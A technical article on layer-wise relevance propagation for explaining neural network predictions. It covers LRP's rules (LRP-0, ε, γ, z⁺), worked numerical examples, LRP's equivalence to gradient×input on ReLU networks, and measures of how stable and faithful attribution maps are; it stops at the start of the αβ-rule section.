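# Layer-wise relevance propagation and the stability of neural network attributions compared with gradient methods

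## What an attribution map is and what it means for one to be stable

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 as a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. LRP passes the score behind a prediction back through the network, layer by layer, until each input feature, such as a pixel, has a share of it. The result is an attribution map, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. For images, people usually view it as a heatmap.

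The most common alternatives to LRP build their maps from gradients, the derivatives of the score with respect to the input. Gradient maps are known to be unstable, in that two images that look the same to a person and get the same answer from the network can have very different maps. A doctor who consults such a map to see why a network flagged a scan therefore has reason to distrust it. LRP maps often look less noisy, but whether they are more stable depends on what disturbs them and how one measures the change in the map.

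### The network and its score

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the raw outputs of these neurons are called logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

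Attribution methods usually explain the logit of one class, written f(x) for an input x, rather than its probability. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the logit when they generated images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Within a small region of input space, every neuron stays either on or off, and the slope of f is constant. At the region's border, a neuron switches and the slope can jump.

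Developers use attribution maps to find out what a network has learned in training. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) examines a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. Most of the high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which developers could not have discovered from accuracy figures alone.

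### Four maps built from gradients

The gradient map is the oldest and simplest of the group. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image it is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. The map shows which pixels would need to change least to move the score most.

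The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, but a feature can contribute a lot to the output even where the output is insensitive to small changes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-neuron example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but all of the rise happens before x = 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, which researchers call saturation, so the gradient map gives the only feature a score of zero.

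Gradient×input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that feature were set to zero. For a linear model without a bias, the estimate is exact and the scores add up to the output. The method does not fix saturation (in the example, 2 × 0 is still 0). Also, where black is coded as zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017). Gradient×input is closely related to LRP, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves conditions under which it equals or approximates one of the LRP rules.

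Integrated Gradients is the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for saturation. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-neuron example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature receives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations usually approximate the integral to within 5%. The scores measure how much each feature contributed to the difference between this output and the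 baseline's output, so they depend on the baseline. For example, a pixel that is black in both images gets a score of 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the straight line can run through images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

SmoothGrad addresses noise in the map. Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps between two images that a person could not tell apart and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuated sharply. Their method therefore averages the gradient maps of n copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

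SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + ηₖ), with ηₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that maps hardly improved beyond 50 noisy copies. SmoothGrad measures how the score responds to small changes, on average, over a neighbourhood of the input. Sarpong and Commey note that, in the limit of many copies, the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score blurred by Gaussian noise. The map is smoother because it explains a smoother model. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the noise in the original map was meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues thought it mostly wasn't, but they allowed that scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision.

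### Three ways to disturb a map

The less an attribution map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same, the more stable it is. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, because people can use an explanation to anticipate what the model will do with a slightly different input only if the explanation roughly holds for nearby inputs.

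The mildest test adds random noise to the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did this with an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The predicted probability barely changed, while the maps from several methods varied considerably.

A harsher test lets an adversary choose the change. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the same paper reports a search for the nearby image that would alter the gradient map most. The map changed substantially, while the network's probability for the breed went only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also chose the target map in advance. Such a manipulation has to keep the network's output almost constant, bring the map close to the target, and stay too small for a person to notice. Passing the noise test does not protect a map against this, because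 a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and random noise is very unlikely to hit on the combination of changes that an optimiser would find.

The third test keeps the input fixed and changes the model. Whether the map should change depends on how the model was changed. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should get identical maps, even if their internal structures differ. Gradient maps and Integrated Gradients meet this condition, but LRP does not, because its result depends on the individual layers. Equal outputs on a test set alone do not guarantee identical gradient maps, since two networks can agree on every image in the set and still have different slopes there. When someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, the map should change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check, and Sarpong and Commey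 treat it as a necessary condition, because a map that stays the same after the network loses everything it learned cannot be explaining the network.

### Measuring the change

Write e(x) for the attribution map of input x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map within a radius r of the input:

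SENS(x, r) = max ‖e(y) − e(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

In practice they estimate the maximum by sampling random points y. The estimate can be lower than the true maximum but never higher, so the published figures are a better guide to behaviour under noise than under attack.

A local Lipschitz constant divides the change in the map by the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all y near x

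Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated the Lipschitz constant with a short search for the worst case, using an optimiser that had 200 attempts per image for most methods. Maximum sensitivity is never larger than r times this constant, but a bounded maximum sensitivity does not guarantee a finite constant. For example, the gradient of ReLU(x) is 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. Two inputs on either side of zero therefore have maps that differ by 1 however close together they are. As the inputs get closer, the ratio of the difference between their maps to the distance between them grows without limit, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1. SmoothGrad removes this jump by averaging gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a finite Lipschitz constant, which shrinks as σ grows and does not depend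 on the number of input features.

Both measures depend on scale. Multiplying a map by ten raises them tenfold, although the heatmap looks the same, so comparisons between methods need normalised maps. Dombrowski and colleagues scaled each map so that its scores sum to one, then compared pairs of maps in three ways. Pearson correlation is 1 when the scores in two maps rise and fall together exactly, and it ignores any overall shift or positive rescaling. The structural similarity index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch, and is also 1 for identical images. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding scores, and is 0 for identical maps. A very small error can still reflect a large difference relative to the scores. On a 224 × 224 map whose scores sum to one, the average score is about 0.00002, so an error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ means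 that the typical difference is as large as the average score.

All of these measures treat a change in the map as a defect if the input hardly changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the model may have changed its behaviour in between. In a small two-layer network they found slightly shifted inputs that kept their predicted class while their internal representations came to resemble those of the other class. A faithful map ought to change in such a case. Their relative stability measures therefore divide the percentage change in the map by the change inside the model. The version for outputs, with h for the logits, is:

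ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(y)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(y)‖, c)

The maximum runs over nearby inputs y with the same predicted class, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version divides by the relative change in a hidden layer's activations, and a third divides by the relative change in the input. A high value means that the attribution is unstable.

On three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income, Agarwal and colleagues found that no method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions of the measure. LRP was not among the seven methods they compared. The measure divides feature by feature, however, so features with scores near zero can dominate the result. Targeted manipulations are also designed to leave the output almost unchanged, so the size of the ratio then depends on the choice of c.

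The stability formulas reflect a disagreement about whether a map should be more stable than the model it explains. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that the answer depends on the map's purpose. Someone debugging a network wants an exact trace from output to input, including any erratic dependencies. Someone studying the phenomenon that the network models needs to know which features the network uses consistently, so the map should be more stable than the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) builds this distinction into a variant of Integrated Gradients by splitting the change in a map into the network's response to the disturbance and a part added by the method's weighting of gradients.

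### Why a stable map can be worthless

A method that returns the same map for every input has a maximum sensitivity of zero, and no attack can change its map, but the map contains no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues show formally that a constant map is the best possible one by their own measure of sensitivity. Requiring the scores to add up to the output does not help much, because a method could divide the output equally among all pixels. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) uses such a uniform map as an example of an explanation that is stable but does not distinguish between classes.

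A stability score therefore needs to be paired with a faithfulness score, which measures how well the map reflects what the model used. Faithfulness is usually tested by removing features and measuring how the output changes. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes pixel-flipping, which replaces pixels with zero or a random value, starting with the highest-scored, and runs the network on each altered image. If the highest-scored pixels mattered to the model's output, the output drops quickly. Maess and colleagues summarise the test by the area under the resulting curve, where smaller is better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) removes whole regions and measures the area over the curve, so larger is better. A constant map gives every feature the same score, so it can do no better than removing features in random order.

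Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out early that an image full of blanked pixels looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so its score in a removal test may drop for that reason alone. Maess and colleagues make the altered images more natural by filling in removed pixels using their surroundings, and they stop after 5% of the image. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical solution called ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new network on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a lot of computation. It also tests a retrained network instead of the one the map was meant to explain.

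Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness without a ranking. Their infidelity score treats the map as a forecast: for a random change I to the input, the map predicts an output change of I·e(x), and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction,

INFD(x) = E[(I·e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

With this score they could check whether smoothing makes a map more stable but less faithful. On MNIST, SmoothGrad cut the gradient map's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, smoothing a version of the map multiplied by the input cut infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left maximum sensitivity at 1.15. They recommend only modest smoothing, because heavy smoothing could push a map towards the constant one.

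Recent comparisons report both properties together. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scores gradient methods alongside two LRP rules for distributing relevance. Lower scores are better in both columns, and the SmoothGrad and LRP scores use settings chosen for faithfulness.

| Method | Pixel-flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.19 | 0.726 |
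| LRP, ε-rule | 4.91 | 1.262 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 4.43 | 0.745 |

The ε-rule beats SmoothGrad on pixel-flipping even though its maximum sensitivity is about 70% higher. The γ-rule is about as stable as SmoothGrad and more faithful than both. The two LRP rules differ more in stability than the ε-rule and the plain gradient do, so a claim that "LRP is stable" means little unless it specifies the rule.

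## How relevance is passed back through a network

All LRP rules follow the same procedure and differ only in how they divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the procedure in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied it to two kinds of image classifier widely used at the time, neural networks and "bag of words" models, the latter of which classify an image by the local patterns it contains. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes LRP as an extension of an earlier contribution-propagation algorithm.

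A linear model's score is a bias plus one contribution from each feature. Bach and colleagues wanted a similar sum for nonlinear networks, with positive relevance for evidence in favour of the class and negative relevance for evidence against it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show why the signs are useful. They trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones, using photographs in which a bold watermark usually appeared with a smile. In the LRP map of one unsmiling face, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and the bold watermark had negative relevance, which showed that the network relied on the watermark.

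Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a requirement called conservation, which says that the relevance in each layer must add up to the output score. Many rules meet this requirement, including some that give misleading results. In their example, a rule divides the score of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up correctly, but every feature gets the same sign as the score, so evidence against the class looks like evidence for it.

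A gradient-based alternative finds a nearby image where the score is zero and uses the gradient there to explain the difference between the two images. However, the nearest such image may look identical to the original, which makes the resulting map uninformative. LRP avoids this problem because it doesn't need a second image.

### The algorithm

LRP takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass:

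1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score, f(x), and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
3. Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed into it.
4. Add up what each neuron in the lower layer receives. The sum is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, layer by layer, down to the input features.

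The rule enters at step 3. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, wᵢⱼ the weight from i to neuron j in the layer above, and zⱼ the sum that neuron j computes before applying its non-linear function. Without a bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives each input the fraction of the relevance that matches its fraction of this sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A ReLU neuron that is off has an activation of zero. It contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and has none to pass on. For the remaining neurons, conservation follows in one line, because the fractions for each neuron j add up to one:

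Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · (Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ) / zⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input x = (1, 2), the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and f = 6 − 1 = 5.

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. The output is the sum of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so the relevance of h₁ is 6/5 × 5 = 6 and the relevance of h₂ is −1/5 × 5 = −1.

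Next, each hidden neuron's relevance goes back to the two inputs, which contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, and 3 and −2 to h₂.

| Input | From h₁ (relevance 6) | From h₂ (relevance −1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 3/1 × (−1) = −3 | −1 |
| x₂ | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | −2/1 × (−1) = 2 | 6 |

The map is (−1, 6), which adds up to the score of 5. h₂ lowers the score, but the second input, x₂, reduces h₂, so x₂ gets positive relevance from h₂.

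The fractions for h₂ are 300% and −200%. They add up to 100%, but each exceeds 100% in magnitude because the two contributions, 3 and −2, nearly cancel. The fractions grow without limit as the contributions come closer to cancelling, which Bach and colleagues listed as a drawback of the rule. Their remedies became the ε-rule, which adds a constant to the magnitude of the denominator, and the αβ-rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

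### What biases do

Most trained networks have biases, so that zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs of neuron j together receive

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

and the bias absorbs the rest. Suppose h₁ in the example has a bias of 1. Its activation rises to 4, the score to 7 and its relevance to 8. The two inputs still receive 2 and 4 from h₁, and the bias keeps the remaining 2. The final map is still (−1, 6), which now accounts for only 5 of the 7 points. A bias of −1 has the opposite effect. The score falls to 3 while the map again adds up to 5, so the bias has injected relevance rather than absorbed it.

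One can also leave the bias out of the denominator, which divides all the relevance among the inputs. With a bias of 1, the map becomes (−⅓, 7⅓), which adds up to 7. Conservation is then exact, but part of each feature's score comes from a constant unrelated to that feature. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, keep the bias in the denominator and use conservation to check their code by setting all biases to zero and confirming that the relevances add up to the score.

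### Why LRP-0 equals gradient×input

There is a quicker way to get the map in the worked example. Both hidden neurons are on, so around this input the network computes

f = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂

The gradient is (−1, 3). Multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives (−1, 6), which is exactly the LRP-0 map.

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues showed in *Not Just a Black Box* that this is no coincidence. Consider the relevance that travels from an output neuron k through a hidden neuron j to a neuron i below it. For a ReLU neuron that is on, the sum zⱼ equals the activation aⱼ, so the relevance arriving at i along this path is

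(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · Rₖ

The activation aⱼ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. At the output, the relevance Rₖ equals the score aₖ, so these cancel too. This leaves aᵢ times the weights along the path, wᵢⱼwⱼₖ. The gradient is the sum of such products of weights over all paths through active neurons.

Marco Ancona and colleagues turned this into a proof by induction in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The claim is that Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ for every neuron. It holds at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. If it holds in one layer, then in the layer below

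Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ

The last step relies on the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ, which for a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when off. This is also the slope of the ReLU, so the sum is the chain rule. At the input layer, the claim becomes Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is gradient×input. The proof also works for networks with biases if the denominators include them. Without biases, the values in the map also add up to the score.

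For ReLU networks, LRP with the basic rule produces a map that a gradient method also produces. Early descriptions of LRP gave a different impression. A month before Shrikumar and colleagues posted their proof, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) noted that LRP "does not use gradients". This is true of the procedure, which works even for activation functions that have no derivative.

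### What LRP-0 inherits from the gradient

LRP-0 therefore has the same stability as gradient×input, including its jumps. In the example network with x₁ fixed at 1, h₂ switches off as x₂ rises past 3. The map is close to (−1, 9) just below 3 and close to (2, 6) just above it, while the score is about 8 on both sides. The first feature changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it, although the input and score have barely changed.

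The jump occurs when h₂ switches off, and the large fractions from the worked example do not cause it. As x₂ approaches 3 from below, the contributions to h₂ come closer to cancelling, and the fractions grow without limit. The relevance of h₂ shrinks at the same rate, because it is proportional to the activation. At x₂ = 2.9, for example, h₂ has a relevance of −0.1 and the fractions are 30 and −29, so the inputs receive −3 and 2.9. These amounts stay moderate until h₂ switches off, when they drop abruptly to zero.

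If a study finds that LRP is more stable than gradient×input on a ReLU network, the advantage must come from something other than the basic rule, such as the constant ε, extra weight for positive contributions, or special treatment of biases or certain layers. Ancona and colleagues tested the ε-rule with a negligible constant, and on Inception V3, a large image classifier, its maps were as noisy as those of the gradient methods. All of these methods poorly predicted whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

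LRP-0 also shares the gradient's problem with saturation, since a ReLU neuron that is off passes nothing back. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient×input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each activation with its value for a reference input and found both patterns. The network's activation functions were piecewise linear, so LRP-0 would have missed GATA too.

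### Other activation functions

The proof by induction also shows that, for any activation function g, LRP-0 is gradient×input with the slope g′(z) in the chain rule replaced by the ratio g(z)/z. If g passes through the origin, this ratio is its average slope between 0 and z. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at −1 and 1. At z = 3 its slope is only about 0.01, so the neuron contributes almost nothing to a gradient map, but the ratio is about 0.33. In networks with tanh, saturation therefore affects LRP-0 less than it affects gradients.

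For functions that do not pass through the origin, the ratio of output to input can become very large near zero. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope is never more than 0.25. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, equals about 0.69 at zero and has a ratio of about 70 at z = 0.01. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful maps on networks with either function, and that the scores were concentrated on a few features. They suspected that the large ratios were the cause.

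### Computing relevance with modified gradients

Because LRP is so close to gradient×input, standard automatic differentiation software can handle most of the computation. Ancona and colleagues needed only a few lines of code, which replace the derivative of each activation function with the function's output divided by its input. Computing the gradient as usual and multiplying it by the input then gives the LRP map.

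Arras and colleagues leave the derivatives alone and rewrite the forward pass instead. They replace an activation g(z) with

z · [g(z)/z]

and have the software treat the bracket as a constant. The value is the same as before, so the network's prediction does not change. When the software differentiates the expression, however, it gets the bracket, g(z)/z, instead of the true slope. Linear layers need no modification at all. The same trick works for other rules, including the z⁺-rule, which uses positive contributions only.

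The gradient version involves no division in the linear layers. A program that applies the LRP-0 formula directly has to divide by zⱼ, so it needs a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the constant distorts the result most where zⱼ is small. The gradient version is also faster. For a variant of LRP designed for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Arras and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.8 to 2 times on the language model BERT and about 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly in every layer.

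### Pooling, normalisation and residual connections

Image classifiers contain several other kinds of layer. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. It is still a weighted sum, so the LRP-0 formula applies unchanged.

Pooling layers shrink an image by combining neighbouring activations. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so each activation receives relevance in proportion to its size. If the activations are 1 and 3, they get a quarter and three quarters of the relevance. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, and the usual rule, like gradient×input, gives all the relevance to that one. This adds another source of jumps, because if two activations are 1.00 and 1.01, a tiny change in the input can move all the relevance from one position to the other.

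Batch normalisation rescales the sum z that a neuron computes, using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that stay fixed after training:

y = s · (z − μ)/σ + t

Here s and t are learned constants. Because only z varies, one can merge this step into the preceding layer by multiplying its weights by s/σ and changing its bias from b to s(b − μ)/σ + t. The merged layer computes the same output as the original two, and LRP treats it like any other layer.

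Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, instead pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged. The two choices can lead to very different maps. Suppose a neuron with no bias computes a sum of 4, and normalisation subtracts a mean of 3, leaving 1. After merging, the layer has a bias of −3, and under LRP-0 the inputs together receive four times the neuron's relevance. If relevance passes through unchanged, they receive exactly the neuron's relevance. However, passing it through unchanged is risky with LRP-0, because the sum before normalisation can be close to zero when the normalised value is not, and then nothing offsets the huge fractions. Otsuki and colleagues avoid this problem by using the z⁺-rule, under which no fraction can exceed one.

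Some networks, including transformers, use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation from the current input and is therefore non-linear. Arras and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear and allows LRP-0 to be applied. The result no longer equals gradient×input, because the true derivative also includes each activation's effect on the standard deviation.

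A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 16 such blocks. When LRP passes relevance back through the network, it has to divide the relevance of each sum between the block and the residual connection. Suppose the residual connection contributes 3 and the block contributes −2, so the sum is 1, and the relevance to divide is also 1.

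| Rule | Bypass | Block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split by absolute size | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Otsuki and colleagues chose the split by absolute size. Their ablation experiments, which compared versions of the method with different parts changed, supported both this choice and the decision to send relevance through the bypass. Neither branch can receive more than the total relevance, so the shares do not become very large when the branches nearly cancel. However, Bach and colleagues gave this same formula as their example of a misleading rule. It discards the signs of the contributions, so the block gets positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. The maps also tended to concentrate too much on irrelevant regions, so Otsuki and colleagues rounded the final scores to a few levels.

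### DynamicLRP and rules for single operations

Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as a convolution or an attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions). Every new type of module then needs a new rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead applies rules to single operations such as additions, multiplications and reshaping. The software that computes gradients already records these operations in a graph, and DynamicLRP follows the graph backwards, applying a rule at each step.

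The graph stores only what the gradient computation needs. For an addition c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software does not keep a and b. DynamicLRP needs both values because it splits relevance at an addition in proportion to their absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues do. It creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It then recomputes a and b from those values, splits the relevance, and sends the shares down the path it has already covered. The running time grows with the size of the network at the same rate as for an ordinary gradient computation, but each promise uses extra memory.

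DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and audio, without any network-specific code. Coverage only means that a rule exists for an operation, so Lee and Millan Arias also tested faithfulness on four networks. For the image classifier VGG16, they ran pixel-flipping from the most relevant pixels down and from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established module-based LRP toolbox, and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. DynamicLRP ran about a quarter slower than Zennit and used 2.3 GB of memory, compared with Zennit's 1.4 GB.

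## What the parameters of the rules do to the map

LRP-0 matches gradient×input on ReLU networks, so only the other LRP rules can give different results there. Most of them change how a neuron divides its relevance when its inputs partly cancel. Let cᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, with positive part cᵢⱼ⁺ = max(cᵢⱼ, 0) and negative part cᵢⱼ⁻ = min(cᵢⱼ, 0). Sums over k run over all inputs to neuron j.

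### The ε-rule

The ε-rule adds a constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

Adding ε with the same sign as zⱼ keeps the denominator away from zero, so the fractions can't grow without limit. Some papers leave out the sign, including *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024). This makes no difference when zⱼ is positive, but if ε = 0.5 and zⱼ = −0.5, the denominator is zero.

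The ε term also causes relevance to be lost, because neuron j passes on only the fraction |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε) of what it receives. In the two-layer example from the previous section, with ε = 0.5 in both layers, the output neuron (sum 5) loses 1/11 of its relevance, h₁ (sum 3) loses 1/7 and h₂ (sum 1) loses 1/3. The map changes from (−1, 6) to (−0.26, 4.33). The new map adds up to 4.07, so ε has absorbed 0.93 of the score of 5.

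Neurons with small sums lose the largest share of their relevance, and these are often the neurons where cancellation inflates the fractions. The rule therefore shrinks the relevance that weakly active neurons pass back, and this removes the jump in LRP-0 when h₂ switches off. At x₂ = 2.9, just before the switch, h₂ passes back −3 and 2.9 under LRP-0. With ε = 0.5, it passes back −0.47 and 0.45, and these amounts shrink smoothly to zero as h₂ does.

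Because ε is an absolute amount, the same value can have a strong effect in one layer and a negligible one in another. Multiplying all activations in a layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but makes ε much weaker in that layer. The parameters of the γ-rule and the αβ-rule set ratios, so rescaling does not change their effect.

### The γ-rule and the z⁺-rule

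The γ-rule preserves the total and gives positive contributions extra weight:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ + γcᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ(cₖⱼ + γcₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 + γ shows that this is LRP-0 with every negative contribution divided by 1 + γ. With γ = 1, negative contributions count half as much, and with γ = 1000 they hardly count. The contributions to h₂ in the example are 3 and −2. With γ = 1 they act like 3 and −1, so the fractions shrink from 300% and −200% to 150% and −50%.

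As γ grows, the rule tends to the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖcₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

To prove this, divide the top and bottom of the γ-rule's fraction by γ:

(cᵢⱼ/γ + cᵢⱼ⁺) / (Σₖcₖⱼ/γ + Σₖcₖⱼ⁺)

As γ → ∞, the terms divided by γ vanish and the z⁺ fraction remains, provided that neuron j has at least one positive contribution. The whole map also converges, because each of its scores is the output score times a finite sum of products of such fractions. An active ReLU neuron without a bias always has a positive contribution, but one that is active only because of its bias may have none. If it has none, the γ-rule equals LRP-0 for every γ, and the z⁺-rule would divide zero by zero.

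All fractions under the z⁺-rule lie between 0 and 1, so nearly cancelling inputs cause no trouble. But if the score is positive, no feature can get negative relevance, and the map cannot show evidence against the class. The rule can also miss large differences between networks. Vukadin and colleagues compare two small networks whose inputs are both 1, whose hidden neurons are both 1 and whose output, the sum of the hidden neurons, is 2:

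- Network A has hidden neurons ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂).
- Network B has hidden neurons ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−5x₁ + 6x₂).

The z⁺-rule divides the score equally between the two inputs in both networks, whereas LRP-0 gives (1, 1) for network A and (−3, 5) for network B. Setting x₁ to zero in network B raises the output from 2 to 6, so the z⁺-rule's equal split is badly wrong for x₁ in that network.

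A small γ can be worse than none. A neuron can be active even though its contributions add up to a negative number, either because it has a large positive bias or because its activation function lets some negative values through. As γ rises from zero, the denominator of the γ-rule then passes through zero. With contributions of 2 and −3, for example, this happens at γ = 0.5, and the fractions become huge on either side of that value. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, exclude such cases when they prove limits on the size of relevance values. They require γ > 1 and, in every neuron that has positive contributions,

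γ > (N/P)²

where P is the sum of the positive contributions and N the size of the sum of the negative ones. Contributions of 2 and −3 call for γ above 2.25. If the negative contributions are ten times as large as the positive ones, γ has to exceed 100.

### The αβ-rule

The αβ-rule gives positive and negative contributions separate denominators:

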